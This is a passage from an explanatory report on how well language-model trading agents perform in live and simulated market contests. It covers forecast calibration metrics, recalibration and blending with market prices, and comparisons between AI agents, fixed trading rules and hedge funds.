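The best-looking results come from *LiveTradeBench*, in which 21 models each managed a simulated portfolio of 15 large US stocks and cash between 18 August and 24 October 2025. All 21 made money, with returns ranging from 1.8% to 6.3%. The agents could only bet on prices going up, and they paid no fees or spreads. The obvious explanation for every model making money is that those stocks rose. The results table has no index fund or equal-weighted portfolio for comparison, so it doesn't show whether any model earned alpha.

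Yu and colleagues checked whether the agents were guessing by replaying each portfolio with a delay. If an agent's decisions used fresh information well, acting on them late should have reduced its returns. On Polymarket, longer delays reduced returns by about 2%. In stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved the average return, so the agents' newest decisions can't have added much.

The same 21 models also traded ten Polymarket contracts, again with pretend money and no costs. Seventeen lost money, and the median loss was 22%. GPT-4.1, which had the best return in stocks, lost 34%. These losses were much larger than the 1.1% average loss in *Prediction Arena*, even though that test charged real costs. One likely reason is that *LiveTradeBench* gave its agents a fixed list of contracts, while those in *Prediction Arena* could look for contracts they preferred and put at most 15% of their money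 into each.

| Test | Money per agent | Length | Trading costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | $10,000, real | 57 days | Included | 0 of 6 in profit |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | $10,000, real | 4 weeks | Included | 0 of 6 in profit, one made no trades |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | $10,000, real | 17 days | Included | 2 of 6 in profit |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | $10,000 per contest | 2 weeks | Not given | 6 of 32 results in profit |
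| HKU currency test | $100,000 | 6 weeks | Not given | +9.9% to −15.1% |
| LiveTradeBench, US stocks | Simulated | 50 trading days | None | 21 of 21 in profit |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Simulated | 50 trading days | None | 4 of 21 in profit |

Two other projects did compare agents with a benchmark. In *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), six models traded US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and had to find all the news themselves. Most earned poor returns and managed risk badly, but some strategies beat the market, more often in the US than in China. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the US market being easier to trade in and less dependent on government policy. That may be right, but the models have presumably also read more about US companies.

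The other project, Agent Market Arena, runs several agent designs on several models, with daily trades and equal starting capital. AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets* reports that most of the agents struggled to beat buying and holding, and that the agent's design mattered more than the choice of model. A problem with Nof1's early prompts suggests why. They listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them backwards even though the prompts explained the order, so a falling price looked like a rising one. A customer therefore can't assume that the model that won a contest will do equally well in her broker's app.

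### Skill or luck

*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) compared Alpha Arena's leaders with simulated traders that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the better of the two. This is weak evidence of skill, especially because the contest had six entrants. If six people traded at random and independently, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them did that well.

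A week later, most of the gains had gone. DeepSeek was still up 46% when Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* recorded the standings near the end of the season, but it finished up 5%. Its result would have looked much better if the contest had ended a few days earlier.

The t-statistic formula for backtests also applies to live results. To reach a t-statistic of 2 in 17 days, an agent would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 9, and over *Prediction Arena*'s 57 days it would need about 5. These contests are too short to reliably detect any realistic level of skill. Before the first season ended, Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that one run couldn't identify the best model.

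The Kalshi losses are harder to blame on bad luck. The six agents settled 700 positions between them, so luck had more chance to even out, although many of those bets were probably on the same day's weather. Trading costs also reduce every account's returns, so a shorter record is enough to identify an agent that trades too much.

A skilled model should keep winning, and Grok 4.20 has the best claim to skill. It made 10.9% on Kalshi in 23 days before the main *Prediction Arena* test, with a drawdown of only 4.1%, and it won Alpha Arena's second set of contests. But in the main test, which ran for 57 days, it was up 15.5% by 6 February and then lost all of that and another fifth of its starting money. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena's first season and last in Hong Kong. Qwen models won both of those contests, but two other Qwen models lost more than half their money on Polymarket in *LiveTradeBench*.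 The comparison is rough because the model versions and markets differ, but it gives a customer little reason to pick an agent by its last contest result.

As with backtests, the best of many entrants can look good by luck alone. ThinkAdvisor cites a count by Flat Circle, a blog about AI and markets, that covered 11 trading arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

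These contests may understate what agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told the reporter that the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that a language model needs a lot of specialised software and data to have any chance of making money. His company helps people build trading agents, so he has a commercial interest in that claim, but Agent Market Arena's results are consistent with it.

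Public results may also leave out successful agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, on his blog magis, that publicly known trading bots lack techniques that professionals never publish. Anyone who finds a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret, since competitors would copy it. Public results are therefore a poor guide to the best agents, but a better one to what a customer gets when she connects a general-purpose model to her account, which is roughly what the contests tested.

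The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were released no later than mid-2026, so the results can't show how well today's models trade. In *LiveTradeBench*, models that people rated more highly in general conversation didn't earn more in stocks and tended to do worse on Polymarket. This isn't good evidence that better models trade no better, because luck affects returns so much over fifty days that it could easily have hidden a real advantage.

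## How overconfident the forecasts are

An agent's forecasts are calibrated if events it gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They are overconfident if the outcomes it favours happen less often than it predicts. It is quicker to check this by scoring the forecasts directly than by looking at the agent's profits, which also depend on the prices it pays and the size of its bets.

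### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose the agent forecasts whether ten companies will beat analysts' sales estimates. It gives five of them a 90% chance, and four succeed. It gives the other five a 60% chance, and two succeed.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency across groups of forecasts with similar probabilities, weighted by group size. For two groups of equal size, one with a gap of 10 points (90% stated against 80% actual) and the other with a gap of 20 (60% against 40%), the ECE is 0.15.

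The Brier score is the mean squared gap between each probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast therefore scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't. For all ten forecasts, the score is

(4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. An agent can't expect to improve its score by exaggerating, because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

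The Brier skill score compares the agent with a forecaster who always states the base rate, the share of events that happened. Six of the ten companies beat their estimates, so stating 60% for every company would have scored 0.24. The agent's Brier score was 0.225, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.225/0.24, or about 0.06, so it did slightly better than the base rate.

The forecaster who always states 60% has an ECE of zero but can't tell one company from another. A low ECE therefore isn't enough. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula that separates the two qualities:

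Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.225 = 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so a lower number is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' actual frequencies are from the base rate, and uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. In this example, the agent's resolution of 0.040 shows that it has some real information about the companies, but poor calibration cancels more than half of that benefit.

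### Five models on KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. The prompts in its benchmark, KalshiBench, included each question and its resolution rules, and told the models to be calibrated.

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Difference | Published ECE | Brier skill score |
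|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 | −0.446 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 | −0.437 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 | −0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 | −0.407 |

Only Claude beat the base rate. GPT-5.2 had the worst ECE despite its extended reasoning, and Nel concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

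That conclusion is doubtful, because some of the models seem to have misread the prompt. The prompt called for a yes-or-no answer and then the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2's accuracy scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, but it gave a probability below 50% only once. It was probably giving its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, Nel's scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek's results show much the same pattern, as do Qwen's and Kimi's to a lesser extent.

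The difference between average confidence and accuracy is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on how a model interpreted the prompt. By this measure, all five models are still overconfident by about 5 to 16 points, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. The Halden trade breaks even at 52.5%, so if the agent's 60% forecast is 8 points too high, the trade loses money on average.

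### Newer models and forecasting systems

Li, Li and Cong asked four Claude models about resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search for news. On about 1,500 questions from the second half of 2025 onwards, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate, which gives a skill score of 0.11 to 0.15. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, and Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve on Sonnet 4.5, even though some of the answers could have been in its training data because of its later cutoff.

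Systems that add research and combine several forecasts do much better. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

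The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with this fixed human record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The bots are mostly specialised systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months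 behind them.

A trader needs to beat the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, where forecasters can see a price or crowd forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price in separate tests, which are reasonable to count because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

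Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses a price from ten days later. The later price makes the test stricter, but also more relevant to traders, who have to buy at today's price.

### Accurate probabilities and poor returns

Even a forecaster that matches the market's accuracy can lose money. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events, 76% of them in sports. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, gave every model the same news and market prices. They then calculated what each model would have earned by betting $1 on every contract, choosing the side that was better value according to its forecast.

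| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Money back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 94.3 cents |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 86.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 90.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 88.3 cents |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 80.5 cents |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 89.9 cents |

GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market and still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. Grok-4 ranked second of the five models on accuracy but fourth on returns, although the returns are uncertain enough that luck could explain their order. The betting rule required the models to bet on every contract, even when their forecasts were close to the price. A sensible trader would skip those bets, so the results understate what the forecasts could earn.

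The ECEs are much lower than on KalshiBench, but this doesn't show that the models are better calibrated. The models had access to the market price, and copying it would have produced an ECE of 0.069.

Brier scores and returns can diverge because an agent's choice of bet depends on whether its forecast is above or below the price. Suppose a contract costs 52 cents and the true chance is 55%. One agent estimates 51%, which is only 4 points off, but it buys "no" for 48 cents and loses 3 cents on average. Another agent estimates 75%, which is 20 points off, but it buys "yes" and gains 3 cents on average. The second agent makes money despite its worse Brier score, unless its high estimate leads it to bet too much.

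### Why models are overconfident

One reason forecasts are overconfident is that prices already reflect most public news, which leaves little for a forecaster to add. After an article about Halden's rising sales, it might be right to raise a forecast from 50% to 52%, but a model that focuses on how convincing the article is might raise it to 70%. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster can improve on a well-calibrated market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Even that may be too high for a busy market. Brier scores square the errors, so an improvement of 0.01 requires prices to be typically about 10 percentage points from the true chance.

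Training may also reward decisive answers. Nel suggests that people who rate models' answers prefer confident ones, which teaches models to sound sure. He also blames the basic objective of predicting text for failing to penalise overconfidence. This is less convincing, because that objective does penalise a model for giving too much probability to the wrong next word, although it doesn't measure whether the "60%" a model writes in an answer matches how often such forecasts come true. Nel didn't test either explanation.

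Market conditions also change. A model trained on several calm years may learn that shares rise after good results, and then predict this with the same confidence in a recession.

Agents trade when their forecasts differ enough from the market price, and those forecasts tend to have larger errors than the rest. For example, an agent might forecast 100 contracts that all cost 50 cents and all have a true 50% chance of paying out. Its estimates are right on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it buys only when its estimate is above 60%, it will buy about 16 contracts. Its estimates for those will average about 65%, which is 15 points too high. Benchmarks that score every question can therefore understate how overconfident an agent is on the trades it makes.

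### Recalibrating and averaging

The simplest remedy is to correct the agent's probabilities using its past results. In the ten-company example, replacing 90% with 80% and 60% with 40% would reduce the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.200 and raise the skill score from 0.06 to 0.17. But this correction is scored on the same ten outcomes it was calculated from, so it would probably do worse on the next ten.

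Platt scaling makes a smoother correction. It converts each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and then applies

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Past forecasts determine a and b. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and a forecast of 60% becomes 55%. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a series of steps instead, but it can overfit when there are few past forecasts.

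Recalibration can make a large difference. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that beat a human crowd only after a recalibration method called Platt scaling, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts. But Platt scaling improves only the reliability part of the Brier score. It can't help an agent tell good companies from bad ones, and a correction fitted to one model may not suit its replacement.

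Averaging several runs can improve accuracy by cancelling random errors. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a leading ForecastBench system that combines several trials for each question. But if every run relies on the same misleading article, the average will be wrong too. Using different models only partly helps. Li, Li and Cong found an average correlation of 0.62 between the models' squared errors on questions from after the Claude models' assumed cutoff. If the errors themselves were that strongly correlated, averaging any number of equally good models would reduce the error variance by at most 38%.

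A team of a few good forecasters is usually enough. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench, using past results to set each model's weight. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest single model. But each group had about 70 pairs, and finding one good pair afterwards is easier than choosing it in advance.

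An average of forecasts can also be too cautious. If two forecasters each reach 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence may justify more than 70%, so it makes sense to recalibrate the average even if each forecaster was already calibrated. Agreement between two runs of one model on the same news doesn't justify a higher probability, because both runs use the same evidence.

### Blending with the market price

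Blending deals more directly with the problem of choosing trades on the agent's largest errors. The customer's software can move each forecast most of the way back to the price:

blended forecast = price + w × (agent's forecast − price)

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best weight w to give the agent's forecast is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the typical size of the market's error and e is the typical size of the agent's. If the market is typically off by 5 points and the agent by 10, the weight is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2.

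Halden's share price of $50 is halfway between the two exits, which implies about a 50% chance of reaching either one first. With a weight of 0.2 on the agent's forecast of 60% and 0.8 on the price-implied 50%, the combined estimate is 52%. That is below the 52.5% needed to break even, so the agent should skip the trade.

Showing the model the price isn't enough to ensure that it makes this adjustment well. Dominus compared ForecastBench's baseline models with and without access to the price, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to the price lowered the score on average. This is a good reason to have ordinary software blend the forecast with the price.

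The best weight depends on the question. On Prophet Arena, several models were more accurate than the market well before an event, but the market did better in the final hours as news arrived. Prices can also be biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An agent that always stays close to the price will repeat those errors.

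### Giving a range or declining to forecast

An agent can also forecast a range instead of a single price. Conformal prediction sets the width of that range from past errors. If the agent has made 99 similar forecasts, the software sorts their errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is $2, a forecast of $50 becomes a range of $48 to $52, which should contain the actual price at least 90% of the time.

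This guarantee assumes that the next error comes from the same conditions as the past ones. If errors follow a normal distribution and market volatility suddenly doubles, a 90% range will contain the price only about 59% of the time. Using only recent errors helps the range adapt, but the range will still be too narrow when a crisis begins. Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026), in *FinAbstain*, warn that recalibration has the same weakness and recommend monitoring calibration continuously.

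FinAbstain, the system Torres and colleagues propose, can also decline to make a forecast. It calculates an uncertainty score from signs such as disagreement between agents, contradictory sources and different answers across repeated runs. If the score is too high, the system can look for more evidence, make no forecast, reduce the position or ask a person. The paper reports 68.8% accuracy when the system answers only 72% of cases, compared with 60.6% for a version that always answers. Torres and colleagues clearly state that these numbers are simulated, but Ren and colleagues list the improvement as a finding in their survey of trading agents.

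Abstention works only if the uncertainty score can identify bad forecasts, and stated confidence alone is a weak guide. In Nel's test, the models' average confidence on wrong answers was only 1 to 5 points lower than their average across all answers. Confidence was somewhat informative for Claude, which was right about 79% of the time when it was more than 90% confident, compared with 69% overall. But if a rule had allowed only Claude's forecasts above 90%, about one in five of those would still have been wrong.

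Training a model to abstain may not solve this. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit of such training comes mostly from better answers, not better decisions about when to decline. A customer can instead use separate software to reject forecasts whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold. She can test that threshold on past forecasts and change it without retraining the model.

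## When a fixed rule does better than a forecast

After the software blended the 60% forecast with the market price, the Halden trade was no longer worth making. If that keeps happening, the customer may wonder why she needs the agent to forecast at all. She could instead give it a rules-based strategy such as trend following, which means buying shares that have been rising and selling them when the rise ends, regardless of why they rose.

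### Six models against five simple rules

In rta-bench-1, the benchmark that replays each headline at its publication time, Wang had language-model agents and simple rules trade the same 56 large US stocks. The test covered the rising market of 2026 (up to 11 November), the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten stocks, but it couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, technical indicators and headlines, and replied with orders. These went through at the next morning's opening price, plus costs.

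Six models from four vendors completed 91 runs, with company names and dates hidden in some runs and shown in others. The table gives the models' average returns with names hidden, followed by the returns from five textbook rules and from two ways of simply holding shares.

| Trader | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
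| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Rule: trend following | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Rule: buy after sharp short-term falls | +4.9% | −8.6% | +6.3% |
| Rule: buy at 20-day highs | −6.5% | −15.1% | +27.6% |
| Rule: buy dips to the 50-day average | +1.1% | −4.2% | +2.2% |
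| Rule: buy after positive headlines | +2.0% | −16.3% | +23.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |

Trend following made more money than any agent in 2020 and 2026. In 2022 it lost 5.9%, and five of the six models did better on average. The agents kept more than half of their money in cash that year, which protects any portfolio when prices fall.

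The other four rules did much worse, and in 2026 four of the six models beat all of them. So the benchmark doesn't show that rules in general beat agents, and picking trend following after seeing this table would be another case of keeping the best of many tries. The stock list probably also helped trend following, because holding winners for months works especially well when every company on the list is known to have stayed large. Wang gives only returns for the rules, so their profits could come from market exposure rather than alpha.

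The evidence against the agents' stock picking is stronger. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, though that alone is weak evidence because the runs lasted only about a year. The average alpha across all the runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Exposure to the market and styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

Wang also scored each of the agents' 9,101 buys and sells. Half of them came out ahead of the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. To see what chance would produce, Wang replaced each stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day and repeated this 1,000 times. Decisions made without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th. The stocks they sold then beat the fund by 0.32% over five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

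The agents also timed the market badly. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak in February 2020, 14% at the low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Five models traded regularly, and they favored stocks with positive news. But the benchmark's news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns. When two of the models traded without any headlines, their total returns changed by −0.3 percentage points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving them headlines about the wrong company didn't measurably hurt their performance either.

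All six models were small or mid-size, so this benchmark doesn't show how well a vendor's most capable model would trade. The agents also made each decision in a single call, without tools or long memory, and traded only the largest US companies. A stronger model that can search for information may find more opportunities in smaller companies, whose stock prices adjust to news more slowly.

### Following a rule without making a forecast

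The agents were much better at carrying out instructions. In one experiment, Wang added a sentence to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt telling it to hold at least 30% in cash whenever the benchmark's market indicator read "uncertain" or "risk-off". The share of its money in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points.

The rule made the account safer, but it was unclear whether it raised or lowered returns, and none of the risk rules in the experiment improved the agent's choice of stocks. A permanent 30% cash floor, which needs no market indicator, cut the drawdown by 12.7 points. It raised returns by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered them by 21.4 points in 2020. The experiment used only one model and nine stocks and index funds, so other agents may follow such rules less reliably.

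In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a system where language-model analysts advise a momentum strategy, which buys recent winners. In their replays, holding a constant share in cash earned about as much as letting the models' view of the market set that share. The system's simulated account, which ran on fixed fallback rules, gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, with a larger drawdown. Because of those rules, the account's return is not evidence about the analysts' forecasts.

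A rule in the prompt may also matter less than the settings around the model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) studied two fleets of live agents and concluded that settings such as a risk slider influenced their behaviour more than the written strategy did.

### A small model against a price rule

In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) ran a similar comparison on Kalshi contracts. They replayed four events from January 2026, covering the price of bitcoin, the temperature in New York and two American football outcomes. Each trader had $1,000 per event and could act every five minutes.

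The language model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The fixed rule was to buy a contract when the price fell to the lower Bollinger band and sell when it rose to the upper one. These bands lie two standard deviations below and above the average of the last 20 prices. A third trader placed small orders at random.

| Trader | Return | Contracts traded | Average result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
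| Bollinger rule | +1.67% | 714 | +9.3 cents |
| Random trader | −0.13% | 83 | −6.2 cents |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −2.77% | 2,077 | −5.3 cents |

The model lost slightly less per contract than the random trader, but far more in total because it traded 25 times as much. It did so even though it was prompted to be conservative and trade only on a clear edge.

Fees explain only part of the loss. For an order that fills immediately, the simulated fee per contract was

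0.07 × price × (1 − price)

The fee is highest when a contract's price is 50 cents, at 1.75 cents per contract, so fees on 2,077 contracts would be at most about $36. The model lost $111, so most of the loss came from the contracts it chose and the prices it paid. The Bollinger rule mostly used orders that wait for another trader to accept them, which cost a quarter as much in fees.

The rule made $64 of its $67 profit on the bitcoin event, which lasted about a day and a half, and placed no trades on the college football event. The comparison covered only four events and one small model, so it is weak evidence that Bollinger bands work and better evidence about the cost of trading too much.

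### Why a weak forecast can be worse than none

Investment researchers have argued for decades about the similar problem of how to divide money among several assets. Mean-variance optimisation uses estimates of each asset's expected return and volatility, and of how closely the assets move together, to calculate the mix with the best balance of return and risk. Equal weighting uses none of these estimates and puts the same amount into each asset.

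In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 optimisation models with equal weighting on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the study and summed up their result in the title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

An example from the working paper, *1/N* (2006), shows how badly optimisation can go wrong. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and they move almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. Now suppose the investor slightly overestimates the first asset's return, at 9%. With equal volatilities, the optimal weight on each asset is proportional to its own expected return minus 0.99 times the other's:

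First asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

Second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Dividing each of the two numbers by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%, so an investor with $10,000 would buy $63,500 of the first asset and sell short $53,500 of the second. The error of one percentage point would leave the portfolio's true expected return at 8% but raise its volatility from 20% to about 26%.

More data reduces such errors very slowly. For 25 US stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that basic optimisation would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of past returns to beat equal weighting. Investors typically use five or ten years.

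Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the inputs rather than the method. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting when the expected returns came from longer histories or simple assumptions. In their 2025 paper of the same title, they point out that the critical studies had used the previous five years' returns as forecasts, although those returns predict the next few years poorly. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that an investor with even modest forecasting ability benefits substantially from optimising.

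These papers' results conflict less than their titles do. DeMiguel and colleagues also attribute most of the damage to bad estimates of expected returns, and they recommend equal weighting as a benchmark for other methods, not as the best way to invest. The choice between equal weighting and forecasts therefore depends on whether the forecaster has skill. An agent that expects 9% from Halden and 8% from a near-identical competitor should put more money into Halden only if its forecasts can reliably distinguish the two. Wang's agents couldn't distinguish the stocks they bought from random ones in the same sector, so equal amounts would have been a sensible default for them.

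### When a rule needs an exception

Fixed rules can also fail when the market changes. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), Wang tested a rule that buys each of the 56 stocks just before the company announces its earnings. It made 71.2 basis points per announcement after costs in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026. Professional trend followers had the same problem in 2025. HedgeCo.Net's *Trend-Following Hedge Funds Falter as Macro & Discretionary Strategies Pull Ahead* cites Reuters figures showing systematic funds down more than 11% by the end of May, while funds run on human judgement were up about 7%. Prices kept reversing, so trend followers bought after rises that didn't last.

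A person or a language model might notice such a change before the rule's owner rewrites it. They can also use facts that the rule leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

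In share trading, too, a fact that the rule doesn't take into account can justify overriding it. Suppose a competitor agrees to buy Halden for $60 a share in cash, and the price jumps from $50 to $59. A trend-following rule buys because the price has risen sharply. But the price can't go much above $60 unless a higher bid arrives, and it could return to $50 if the deal collapses. A language model can work this out from the announcement and cancel the order.

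That example is easy because the exception is clear and almost settles the question. Most news is more ambiguous, and the agents in Wang's second study handled it poorly. Wang collected 409 cases where one of the stocks fell by at least 3% after bad news. In the more elaborate version of the test, the agent described the news, judged whether it would change the company's long-run earnings, estimated how large a fall the news justified, and decided whether to buy.

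When shown the company names, Gemini 3.5 Flash judged that 368 of the 385 falls it assessed were too large. It bought after 96% of all the falls, which is almost the same as following a fixed rule to buy after every one. GPT-5.6 Luna bought after 72%. No agent's purchases beat buying after every fall by more than chance could explain. Stocks whose falls the agents called overreactions did better than the rest over the next 20 trading days, by between 0.31 and 3.18 percentage points depending on the model and version. The sample was too small to tell whether the higher figure, which would be very valuable, was real.

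These cases are harder than the professor's broken leg, because other investors had read the same news and the price had already moved. An agent can add more by spotting that a rule no longer applies, as in the takeover, than by claiming that everyone else has misjudged the news. The customer could therefore let it cancel a rule's trade for a few written reasons, such as an agreed takeover or a trading halt, but not make trades of its own. If it finds an exception every week, it is probably overruling the rule too often. If she records what each cancelled trade would have earned, she will eventually know whether the exceptions help.

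### Hedge funds run by rules and by people

Hedge funds provide a much longer record of both approaches, although the judgement in them is human. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) sorted more than 9,000 funds by the words in their descriptions. They classed a fund as systematic if its description included a term such as "algorithm" or "statistical", and as discretionary otherwise. In a systematic fund, a computer applies the rules with little daily intervention.

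The table shows annual returns from 1996 to 2014, after fees and after removing what common risk factors would have earned. Macro funds bet on markets such as currencies, bonds and commodities, while equity funds pick shares. The last column is the return divided by the volatility.

| Fund type | Adjusted return | Volatility | Return per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
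| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The large lead of systematic macro funds shrinks once their higher volatility is taken into account. It also depends on which risk factors are used to adjust returns. These funds tended to gain in turbulent markets, a form of insurance that investors normally pay for, so the adjustment adds 3.2 points a year to their result. Harvey and colleagues left out macro trend following as a risk factor because it wasn't well documented in 1996. Including it might have shown that part of the systematic funds' alpha was ordinary trend following.

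They conclude that distrust of systematic funds isn't justified, which is a weaker claim than that rules do better. All four researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so a second study is useful. In *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, Chuang and Kuan (2025) used a language model to sort funds from 1994 to 2015 into systematic and discretionary groups. Average returns above the risk-free rate were almost the same in both groups, but systematic funds had higher Sharpe ratios and alphas. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they use the same commercial database and largely the same years.

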